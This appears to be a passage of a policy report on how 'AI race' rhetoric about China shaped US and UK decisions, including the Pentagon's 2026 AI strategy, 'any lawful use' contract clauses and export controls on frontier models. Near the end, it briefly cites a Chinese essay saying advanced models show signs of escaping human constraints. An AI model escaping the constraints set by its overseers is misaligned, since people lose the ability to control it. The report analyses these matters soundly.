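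His notes for the hearing, which a press photographer captured, were blunter. If anyone suggested breaking up Facebook, he planned to say that American technology companies were a "key asset for America" and that a break-up "strengthens Chinese companies". Zuckerberg (2020) made a milder version of this argument in written testimony to the House two years later, calling Facebook "a proudly American company" and contrasting its values with those behind China's internet.

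Other technology companies made the case through a lobby group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members included Amazon, Apple and Google. In 2021 it published a paper on the national security dangers it saw in several antitrust bills. Twelve former security officials then sent Congress a similar letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations that big technology companies funded or were linked to. President Biden had already taken the opposite view in his July 2021 order on competition, saying that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home, not tolerance of domestic ones.

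The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, connected the race framing to the armed forces. Its 2021 final report called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, according to Transformer. The commission also described the concentration of the AI industry in a few firms as a threat to American competitiveness, so it didn't simply represent the views of large companies. The AI Now Institute finds, however, that later policy proposals dealt with this concentration only superficially. Palantir and Scale AI, two defence suppliers, also cited China when they pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. Both won large contracts in those years, but the Pentagon may have wanted their products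 regardless of that argument.

In 2024 the arms-race framing reached state politics. California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

OpenAI's submission to the White House in March 2025, one of the comments that officials collected for the AI Action Plan, is the fullest original document of this kind. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It used the rivalry to support very different requests:

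- Federal law should shield AI companies from some state regulation, SB 1047 being the example, if they cooperate voluntarily with the federal government.
- Companies should be free to train models on copyrighted works. If Chinese developers can use such data and Americans can't, "the race for AI is effectively over".
- New power plants for AI should get exemptions from environmental review, for instance through a national security waiver.
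- The government should fund custom models trained on classified data, and give AI companies faster security clearances.

Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in the submission and reports that OpenAI invoked China in every policy proposal. The count is right if it includes "PRC" and "CCP". OpenAI did invoke China in all five policy areas, but not in every item within them. For example, it didn't mention China when it proposed letting families use college savings plans to pay for electrician training.

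The last request in the list is the most relevant to refusal, because in it OpenAI asked for more national security work. In the same document, OpenAI listed preventing governments from using AI "to threaten or coerce other states" among the principles of "democratic AI", but it didn't explain what that would mean for the Pentagon.

People use the race frame to defend opposite policies. Anthropic has used it to ask for tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Biden's officials used it to justify restricting chips. David Sacks, as President Trump's AI adviser, used it to justify spreading American hardware and software as widely as possible. The frame therefore probably explains little about why people hold the positions they use it to defend.

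### The vocabulary of official texts

Lobbyists have an interest in sounding alarmed, so laws and government strategies may better show how far the race frame has entered policy. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official EU, US and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

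They turned each set of texts into a network of words. A program first joined fixed expressions such as "high risk" into single terms. It then moved a window of 15 words through the texts and recorded which terms appeared together. Guo and Zhang measured the strength of each link with a statistic called normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

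P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means two terms appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always appear together. For example, if 100 of 1,000 windows contain "safety" and 50 contain "stability", chance alone would give 5 windows with both. If 20 windows contain both, four times as many, the top of the fraction is log₂ 4 = 2. The bottom is −log₂ 0.02, or about 5.6, so the score is about 0.35.

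In the EU texts, the word closest to "safety" was "health" (0.52), and procedures such as conformity assessment were the most influential terms in the network. In the American texts, the closest word was "robustness" (0.38), and the most influential terms were sectors such as education, employment and finance. The Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.24), and the most influential terms concerned generated content and its labelling. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure that the state must keep stable. Words for a race, a rival or the military don't appear among the nearly 50 leading terms they list for each jurisdiction.

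The American result is much weaker than the score suggests. The paper counts 15 windows containing "robustness". A window that moves one word at a time catches a single mention 15 times, so the American texts apparently contain the word once, near "safety". The same arithmetic gives about nine mentions of "stability" in the Chinese texts. Only the European result, with 83 mentions of "health", rests on a lot of text.

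Guo and Zhang also argue that the three governments can't be competing over a single asset because they regulate different things under one name, but governments can regulate AI differently at home and still compete for chips, engineers and military advantage. The choice of texts also limits the study, since documents about regulation will mostly contain regulatory words, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that written policy may differ from practice and that they studied too short a period to trace change. Their study is decent evidence that governments can make AI a security matter without describing it as a race, but it can't show whether race talk has grown.

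### Can talk of a race create one?

Finding out what effect the words had is much harder. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, as the campaign against it wanted, but the campaign's warning about China may have made no difference. His veto message objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in 2025, but it didn't become law. An official who repeats a company's phrase may find it persuasive, may expect it to persuade somebody else, or may have reached the same view from intelligence reports. Analysing the text can't establish which of these is true, though experiments and internal records sometimes can.

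Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race could start one. They distinguished the dangers of the rhetoric, of an actual race, and of somebody winning it. The rhetoric can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes people less willing to discuss risks openly and to cooperate. An actual race can lead developers to neglect safety and ethics, and victory might concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls the technology.

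Race talk could do this by feeding the security dilemma, in which each side's preparations seem to confirm the other's fears. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in summer 2025, just as the White House released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

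That is one anecdote, and other evidence points the other way. China published its 2017 plan before most of the American rhetoric, so the rhetoric was at least partly a response to a real plan. Race talk has not ruled out cooperation either. The United States announced official talks with China on AI in September 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of the competition comes from talking about it as a race.

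### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, focuses less on whether the metaphor is accurate than on what people use it to justify. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that a country should win first and regulate later, because every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He finds a narrower version in China, where regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from their 2023 rules on generative AI but kept security assessments and strict control of content. Abiri says the argument works only if three promises all hold.

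The first is that moving fast secures a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too fast for a lead to last. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing capacity. He attributes this to falling costs, openly released models and researchers who change employers. But votes on a chat website are a poor measure of military capability. OpenAI, by contrast, concluded from a narrowing lead that America must hurry. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead makes the leader take more risks, so evidence that leads are short may strengthen the race frame as easily as weaken it.

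The second promise is that removing regulation speeds up innovation. Abiri answers mostly with examples from other industries. British financial regulators let firms test new products under supervision, which cut the time to authorization by 40%. Median review times at the American drug regulator fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, partly by setting up fees to pay for reviews. He concedes that bad rules are expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank banking law, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. These examples show that regulation can be quick, but they don't show that AI regulation will be, and one of his own cases suggests it may be slow. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators completed a security assessment, a delay Abiri uses to show that China does regulate AI.

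The third promise is that reaching the frontier first makes a country safer even if it skips precautions. Abiri expects the reverse. In the near term, he thinks weakly regulated AI would help adversaries with propaganda and cyberattacks. Later it could help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually states might deploy systems that nobody can control. Both the promise and Abiri's reply depend on forecasts. His case for stronger regulation is also a security argument, because he thinks regulation would protect the country better.

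### Why the rivalry might be urgent

People who take the race seriously can accept many of these criticisms. Their best evidence is what Chinese leaders have said, which shows that American companies didn't invent the idea that AI matters to national power. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", and in April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology leading a new technological revolution. Gao Wen, a prominent Chinese computer scientist, described AI in the state newspaper *People's Daily* as a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers".

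The next step in the argument is that a lead can keep the peace. A.F.K. Organski, a political scientist, argued in the 1960s that a much stronger country can get what it wants without fighting, and that a much weaker one would be foolish to fight. On this view, a country that slows down alone gives up this advantage without making anyone else safer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Senate in 2023 that pausing American development would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

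Those who expect AI to improve very quickly add that even a lead of a few months could compound into a decisive one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. His financial interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, though it doesn't make it wrong.

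A better argument about military AI doesn't depend on AGI. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that getting a technology first matters less than working out how to use it. He calls the contest between the United States and China an "adoption competition". An army can copy a rival's model in months, but it may need years to learn where the model fails and how to reorganize around it. If that is right, a refusal that delays adoption could put an army at a disadvantage even when models spread as fast as Abiri says.

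### Is it an arms race?

Scharre nevertheless rejects the term "arms race". Scharre (2021), *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two or more countries' military spending to grow abnormally fast because of competition between them. Normal growth is 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while in an arms race it exceeds 10% and may reach 25%. Scharre cites an estimate that American military research on AI received $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. The share was still only about 1% by the time of his 2025 interview with Rodriguez.

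These figures are rough. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's own AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. It grew about 31% a year, far above Wallace's threshold, but that threshold applies to total military spending. The $800 million is less than a sixth of the estimate for the year before, presumably because the two figures count different things. AI is part of many other systems, so outsiders can't count it as they count ships or missiles.

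A small share of the budget can still have large military effects. Scharre points out that Ukraine disabled Russian warships worth hundreds of millions of dollars with drone boats that cost a few tens of millions. Peter Quaranto, writing for Notre Dame's Kroc Institute in 2026, reports that Israel has used AI to find targets in Gaza and that Ukraine and Russia have used it to guide drones over long distances. He adds that China has displayed four-legged robots that can fire weapons, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026 that the American military would become an "AI-first" force. Scharre says, however, that people still steer most of the drones in Ukraine by remote control, and he expects machines to take over the pace of combat only over several decades.

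Figures for the wider competition support different conclusions. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) compared the best downloadable models with the best closed models on public sale. The leading downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. The research group Epoch AI made a similar comparison for cybersecurity in October 2026. Its *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres. OpenAI compared US and Chinese electricity supplies in another letter to the White House in October 2025.

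| Measure | Date | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best downloadable model (Chinese) behind the best closed models | December 2026 | About 3 months | Raschka |
| Downloadable models behind the frontier in cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre, compared with the world's largest (in Tennessee) | November 2026 | About 7% of its capacity | Epoch AI |
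| Private investment in AI | 2024 | US $109 billion, China $9.3 billion | *Mutually Assured Deregulation* |
| New electricity capacity | 2024 | US 51 GW, China 429 GW | OpenAI |

A speaker can honestly call the contest close by citing the models, or one-sided by citing data centres or investment. OpenAI chose electricity, where China is far ahead, to argue for more American power plants. Each measure has problems. One data centre doesn't represent a country, not all new generating capacity is for AI, and comparisons of public models leave out the ones companies keep private.

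The word "race" also implies that both sides are pursuing the same goal. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. The government has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, as a state project to build AGI would probably require. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 mentions exploring "development paths" towards it. Overall, this is fairly good evidence against a state-led Chinese sprint for AGI, but weak evidence about China's military plans, which an economic programme would be unlikely to describe.

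Scharre rejects the "race" metaphor but takes the rivalry seriously, and he co-wrote a 2025 commentary that called for policies to maintain American leadership in AI. He worries that officials who believe they are in a race may put systems into service before testing them properly. He gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so a military can cut testing even without a foreign competitor.

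### Security arguments for restraint

Security language can also support going slower. In 2023 Amodei used China to argue against a pause. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he outlined a law for the leading AI companies. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block dangerous training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. He still opposes a general pause. Arguments for restraint can attract the same suspicion of self-interest as arguments for speed. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

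That November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a similar warning in an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay said that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that explosive growth in machine intelligence could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. In securitization theory's terms, the essay presents AI itself, not the rival state, as the threat to humanity. Such language gives both governments a reason to cooperate, though an essay doesn't commit Beijing to anything.

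Amodei's proposals for pacing deal only with slowing the development of powerful models, not with refusing to put existing ones to military use. Quaranto applies a security argument to weapons, saying that rival powers share an interest in preventing wars that escalate faster than anyone intends. He reports that more than 120 countries support the goal of a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons. Such a treaty would partly answer the objection that a rival will build whatever one country refuses to build, because its limits would bind both. The United States and a small group of other powerful countries oppose even discussing it, calling it premature or unnecessary.

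## Government decisions made in the name of AI security

The rules and contract terms that follow officials' speeches about an AI race affect a company that wants to refuse military work more than the speeches themselves do. American and British officials have cited security both when removing checks on AI and when keeping AI away from customers. Security may not be the actual cause of these decisions. It can help to compare each one with what the same government did where no rival was involved, and with what other officials decided when they gave the same reason.

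### The AI Action Plan and the data-centre orders

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. It contained more than 90 recommendations, which officials presented as steps towards global dominance in AI. The White House asked the federal standards agency, NIST, to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. It also told agencies to consider a state's AI regulations when deciding where to spend federal money on AI.

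The plan also included checks: government experts were to test leading models for their potential to help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and federally funded laboratories were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. In the defence section, officials proposed agreements to give the Pentagon priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency. That proposal follows the infrastructure frame because its purpose is to ensure that suppliers are available when the military needs them.

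Rivalry with China could plausibly explain the weapons tests and the emergency agreements, but it doesn't explain why a risk guide should stop mentioning climate change. The administration was removing the same subjects from the work of agencies that had nothing to do with AI, so the race was at most a justification for changing the guide.

Trump signed an order on data-centre permits the same day. The order told officials to find exemptions from detailed environmental review, write standard permits for construction that affects rivers and wetlands, and offer federal land. A project needed to meet only one of several conditions to qualify, such as an investment of at least $500 million, more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand, or a contribution to national security. A large enough data centre therefore qualified even if it did nothing for defence. State and local planning rules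 still applied, and opponents of data centres have since used local ballots against them.

President Biden had signed an order on AI data centres six months earlier, in January 2025, that also gave national security as a reason for building them in the United States. It required developers on federal sites to bring enough new clean power to cover their demand, and set conditions on labour and electricity prices. Trump's order revoked Biden's and set no environmental conditions, though it made nearly the same security argument. Trump had also declared an energy emergency on his first day in office and was loosening environmental review for pipelines and mines. He would probably have loosened it for data centres even without an AI race, but the race made the decision easier to defend.

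### What "critical infrastructure" means in law

American law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government sorts it into 16 sectors. Neither AI nor data centres have their own sector, and data centres mostly fall under information technology.

The label does less than its name suggests. A company in one of the sectors gets a federal agency as its point of contact and receives information about threats. It can also tell the government about its weaknesses in confidence, because officials must withhold such reports from freedom-of-information requests. Binding duties come from other laws. In 2022, for example, Congress passed a law to make companies report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours and left the federal cybersecurity agency to write the rules.

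The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president make companies accept defence contracts and prioritise them over other work. The Act defines "national defense" to include protecting critical infrastructure, so calling AI critical infrastructure might help a government argue that the Act applies. The label alone does not oblige a company to serve the armed forces. The president would still have to invoke the Act, and the company could challenge the order in court.

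Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, its first addition to the list since 2015. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, cited cyberattacks, IT failures and extreme weather as the reasons, and health records and bank data as things to protect. The designation set up a team of officials to watch for threats, and gave operators priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre and help coordinating with the emergency services. It imposed no legal duties. The government put those in a separate cybersecurity bill, introduced in November 2025, which covers data centres of at least 1 megawatt.

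The British case is a fairly clear example of the infrastructure frame without the race frame. Kyle could justify the decision without citing a rival state, since a power cut or a faulty software update can also take a data centre offline. The decision removed no ethical or safety checks and gave the government no say over what customers run on the machines.

### From "safety" to "security" in Britain

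In February 2025 Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference and said that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and the use of AI to help develop chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He also added a joint team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI, and promised that the institute would work more closely with the defence ministry's laboratory.

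Three days before the renaming, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Britain and the United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration. Politico wrote in its headline on the renaming that Britain "dances to JD Vance's tune". The timing supports that reading, but the government was also trying to attract AI investment, and the institute had studied weapons and cyber risks from the beginning.

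The institute's work changed less than its new name suggests. It dropped bias as a priority but has continued to test models before and after release and to study whether people could lose control of advanced AI. It never had the power to block a release. People worried about discrimination in, for example, police software lost a source of official research. The change had little direct bearing on refusing military work, except that it brought the institute, which companies invite to test their models, closer to the defence ministry.

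### The Pentagon's memorandum of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a six-page AI strategy. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, sent it to all its senior leaders (Department of War, 2026). His stated reason was that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". Hegseth used the word "race" five times, once in the phrase "AI arms race". He referred to adversaries and the enemy but did not name China in the unclassified text.

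Several of his instructions affect how carefully the military checks AI before using it:

- The Pentagon's AI office must arrange with suppliers to field the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The ability to do this becomes a main criterion for choosing models.
- Testing, certification and security authorization appear in a list of possible "blockers" that officials must eliminate where they slow experiments and deployment.
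- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.
- Officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war".

The last instruction resembles what securitization theory calls an emergency measure, except that Hegseth set no date for the emergency to end. The board cannot waive requirements written by Congress, which only Congress can remove. This limit does not cover most of the Pentagon's own rules on AI, including its policy on autonomous weapons, because they are not statutes.

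The Pentagon's new AI strategy differed from earlier ones more on ethics than on speed. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes it as the third such strategy in four years and notes that the Biden administration's 2023 version also called for rapid adoption of commercial models. The new strategy gave more specific instructions and did not mention ethical use.

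#### "Responsible AI" and "any lawful use"

In the passage on responsible AI, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth banned models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers, which he linked to diversity programmes. He then set a separate requirement that the department use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

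To carry out the second instruction, he ordered the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July 2026. This order made the clause a general rule, though the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, had been questioning suppliers' terms since the previous August. The Pentagon soon enforced the clause against Anthropic.

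Before the clause, a use could be off limits under the law, the Pentagon's own policy, or the supplier's terms. The clause removes the limits set by the supplier's terms. It also leaves a supplier unable to hold the Pentagon to its own policy, since a use may break an internal directive and still be lawful. Officials can change a directive without a vote in Congress, so a company that relied on the policy when it signed would have no contractual protection if the policy changed.

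The law firm Holland & Knight told its clients to expect contract awards to favour firms willing to support unconstrained lawful use. Its *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* points to a conflict between such use and common acceptable-use policies, and suggests that some companies may need separate versions of a product for the military and for other customers. A company could then keep its public usage policy without applying it to the military, the customer most likely to test the policy's limits.

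The race with China explains the 30-day rule well, since the rule only makes sense if being a few months behind is a disadvantage. It explains the clause less well, because Hegseth gave no example of a rival gaining from a supplier's limits, and Michael's public arguments for the clause don't rely on one. The ban on "ideological tuning" has even less to do with China, because Trump had already imposed a similar rule on civilian agencies in July 2025.

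### Which earlier rules survived

The ethical principles that Hegseth left out came from Trump's first administration. In February 2020 the Pentagon committed itself to AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Equitable" meant taking steps to minimize unintended bias, and "governable" meant that people could switch off a system that misbehaved. The Pentagon had already made competition with China and Russia the centre of its defence strategy. The principles coexisted with that rivalry for years, so the rivalry alone is unlikely to have led officials to abandon them.

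The policy on autonomous weapons is older, dating from November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the directive's most recent update as January 2023. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) covers such weapons from design to use in combat. According to a summary by the Department of War, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a weapon must have performed well under realistic conditions. Senior officials must also approve some weapons before development and again before fielding.

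The directive is weaker than people on both sides sometimes suggest. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added the ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits on development. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon said the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". Yet the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it sets out how to get one approved.

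Hegseth did not repeal the directive or the principles by name, but he told the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum. Defense One's report warns that commanders may interpret the surviving policy on human control differently, or ignore it.

On 5 June 2026, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Trump also rescinded Biden's October 2024 memorandum and its guidance, which had banned some uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, and had required extra checks on high-impact uses.

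| Earlier rule | What it did | Position after the two 2026 memoranda |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethical principles (2020) | Set five aims for all military AI | Not repealed by name, but officials must align related guidance with Hegseth's strategy |
| Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Required human judgement, realistic testing and some senior reviews | Still in force in late July 2026, with a revision pending |
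| Biden's memorandum and guidance (2024) | Banned some national security uses and added checks on others | Rescinded |
| Suppliers' usage policies | Limited military uses of a company's models | To give way to "any lawful use" in contracts |

In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for using the pending revision to tighten the directive's definitions, so an update would not have to weaken the directive. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been building an organization to use these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that officials had set deadlines for a command Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

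In NSPM-11, Trump also required testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI systems, barred unlawful surveillance, and made commanders answerable for both lawful use and privacy. He ordered officials to write standard testing methods within 120 days. The privacy group EPIC calls the language on rights "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). How much these duties protect anyone will depend largely on the guidance, some of which is classified.

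The provision most important to the refusal of military uses treats AI as infrastructure. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy. The rule also covers subcontractors, and exceptions last no more than a year.

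A company that declines a contract before signing it isn't obviously in breach of these requirements, but one that builds a refusal into its model might be, because the safeguard could block a use that soldiers rely on. A reasonable government would worry about that in any war. But the penalty extends beyond the risky system, since a company could lose all its national security contracts over its conduct in one.

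### How urgency can lower the accepted risk

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that talk of an arms race changes how much danger people accept from military AI. They distinguish risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will put up with, from a risk threshold, the level above which somebody must act to reduce it. Engineers can estimate how often a system will fail, but deciding how many deaths are acceptable also requires a judgement about values.

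Khlaaf and West's model for setting limits on risk is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the routine risks of life, and a much stricter design target of one per 100 million. He thought technical experts in a democracy should supply the estimates and leave the decision to representatives of the public. Because he did this work during an arms race with the Soviet Union, Khlaaf and West conclude that rivalry doesn't require a country to give up such limits.

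Engineers often express thresholds as safety integrity levels, which state how often a safety function may fail when needed. Suppose a safeguard that should stop an attack on the wrong target has to act 1,000 times in a year:

| Safety integrity level | Permitted chance of failure each time | Failures expected in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1 to 10 |
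| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.1 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.01 to 0.1 |

Each step down the scale allows ten times as many failures. Nobody has agreed which level an AI system that recommends targets should meet. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have used their own tests instead. A traditional safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific place. AI companies tend to measure a model's general capabilities or look for harmful answers, which can't establish that it will identify targets reliably in a given war. If officials accept these tests because they are in a hurry, they lower the safety threshold without a vote.

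They give the example of an Israeli algorithm that used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians were in an area. It did not account for phones that were switched off or for children without phones. A test designed for that use could have exposed the error, but a test of general reasoning would not have.

The "self-fulfilling prophecy" in the paper's subtitle is that a country could weaken itself by hurrying. Commercial models give an enemy new ways to attack, such as tampering with training data, and an army that skips tests to stay ahead may end up relying on systems its rival can sabotage. Annett and Giordano (2026), two National Defense University researchers writing in a personal capacity, make a milder version of the point in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. They support integrating AI but say that pressure to move quickly can reduce tolerance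 for "deep evaluation, debate, and recalibration".

Khlaaf and West don't compare the failure rates that the Pentagon accepted before and after the arms-race talk began, so they do more to show how a threshold could fall than to show that it has. They also refuse to use human performance as a benchmark, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason not to rely on average accuracy alone. But if tired analysts now hit the wrong building more often than the software would, a rule that ignores the comparison could lead to more civilian deaths.

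They mostly blame technologists for taking over a public decision, but a president and his defense secretary relaxed the rules in 2026. Under Starr's division of labour, that isn't wrong in itself, though it still matters whether Congress and the public had a real chance to discuss the level of risk. An internal memorandum with a classified annex gave them little chance to do so.

### The Pentagon's answer

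Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how far a model does what its users intend. Khlaaf and West had described a similar change in accepted risk the year before, but Hegseth presents it as good judgement. Michael made the same case in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, saying that speed "defines victory in the AI era".

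Delay can kill people. If a system for shooting down drones would save four soldiers a month and full testing takes three months, waiting for the tests would mean 12 deaths. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that the system has a fault that would kill 30 people, and that the tests would find it. Skipping the tests would then cause six deaths on average, so the army should go ahead without them. If the chance of a fault is 50%, the average rises to 15 deaths and the army should wait.

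The Pentagon's claim that delay is the greater risk holds for some systems but not others. A tool that summarizes maintenance records can go into service quickly because its mistakes do little harm. Testing is more valuable for an autonomous weapon. The balance also depends on whose losses are counted, since delay mostly endangers a country's own soldiers, while a targeting error may kill foreign civilians. People who consider only their own side's losses will want to deploy faster than people who consider both.

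A week after NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth, warning that rushed changes to Directive 3000.09 could lead to American troops being killed by their own side's weapons. He added that an enemy might deliberately trigger such an accident to turn an ally against hosting American bases. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger and who was responsible for limiting civilian harm. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel then took up the subject.

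### When security reasons restricted AI

Export restrictions are the clearest example of decisions caused by rivalry with China. In October 2022 the Commerce Department limited sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Officials said China was using such technology to modernize its armed forces and commit human rights abuses, so the security rationale was partly ethical. The rules cost American companies sales and would have no purpose without a rival. But the rivalry didn't determine how strict they should be. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

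*Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that officials ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched them off for everyone. *US Allows Release of Anthropic's AI Model Amid National Security Concerns* (2026) dates the order to 12 June 2026 and gives the reason as possible misuse by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries. Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 American organizations use Mythos 5.

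The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which officials considered about as capable. NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI complied but argued that keeping the model from people who defend computer networks left infrastructure more exposed. By 1 July the Commerce Department had agreed to lift the controls on Anthropic's models (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026).

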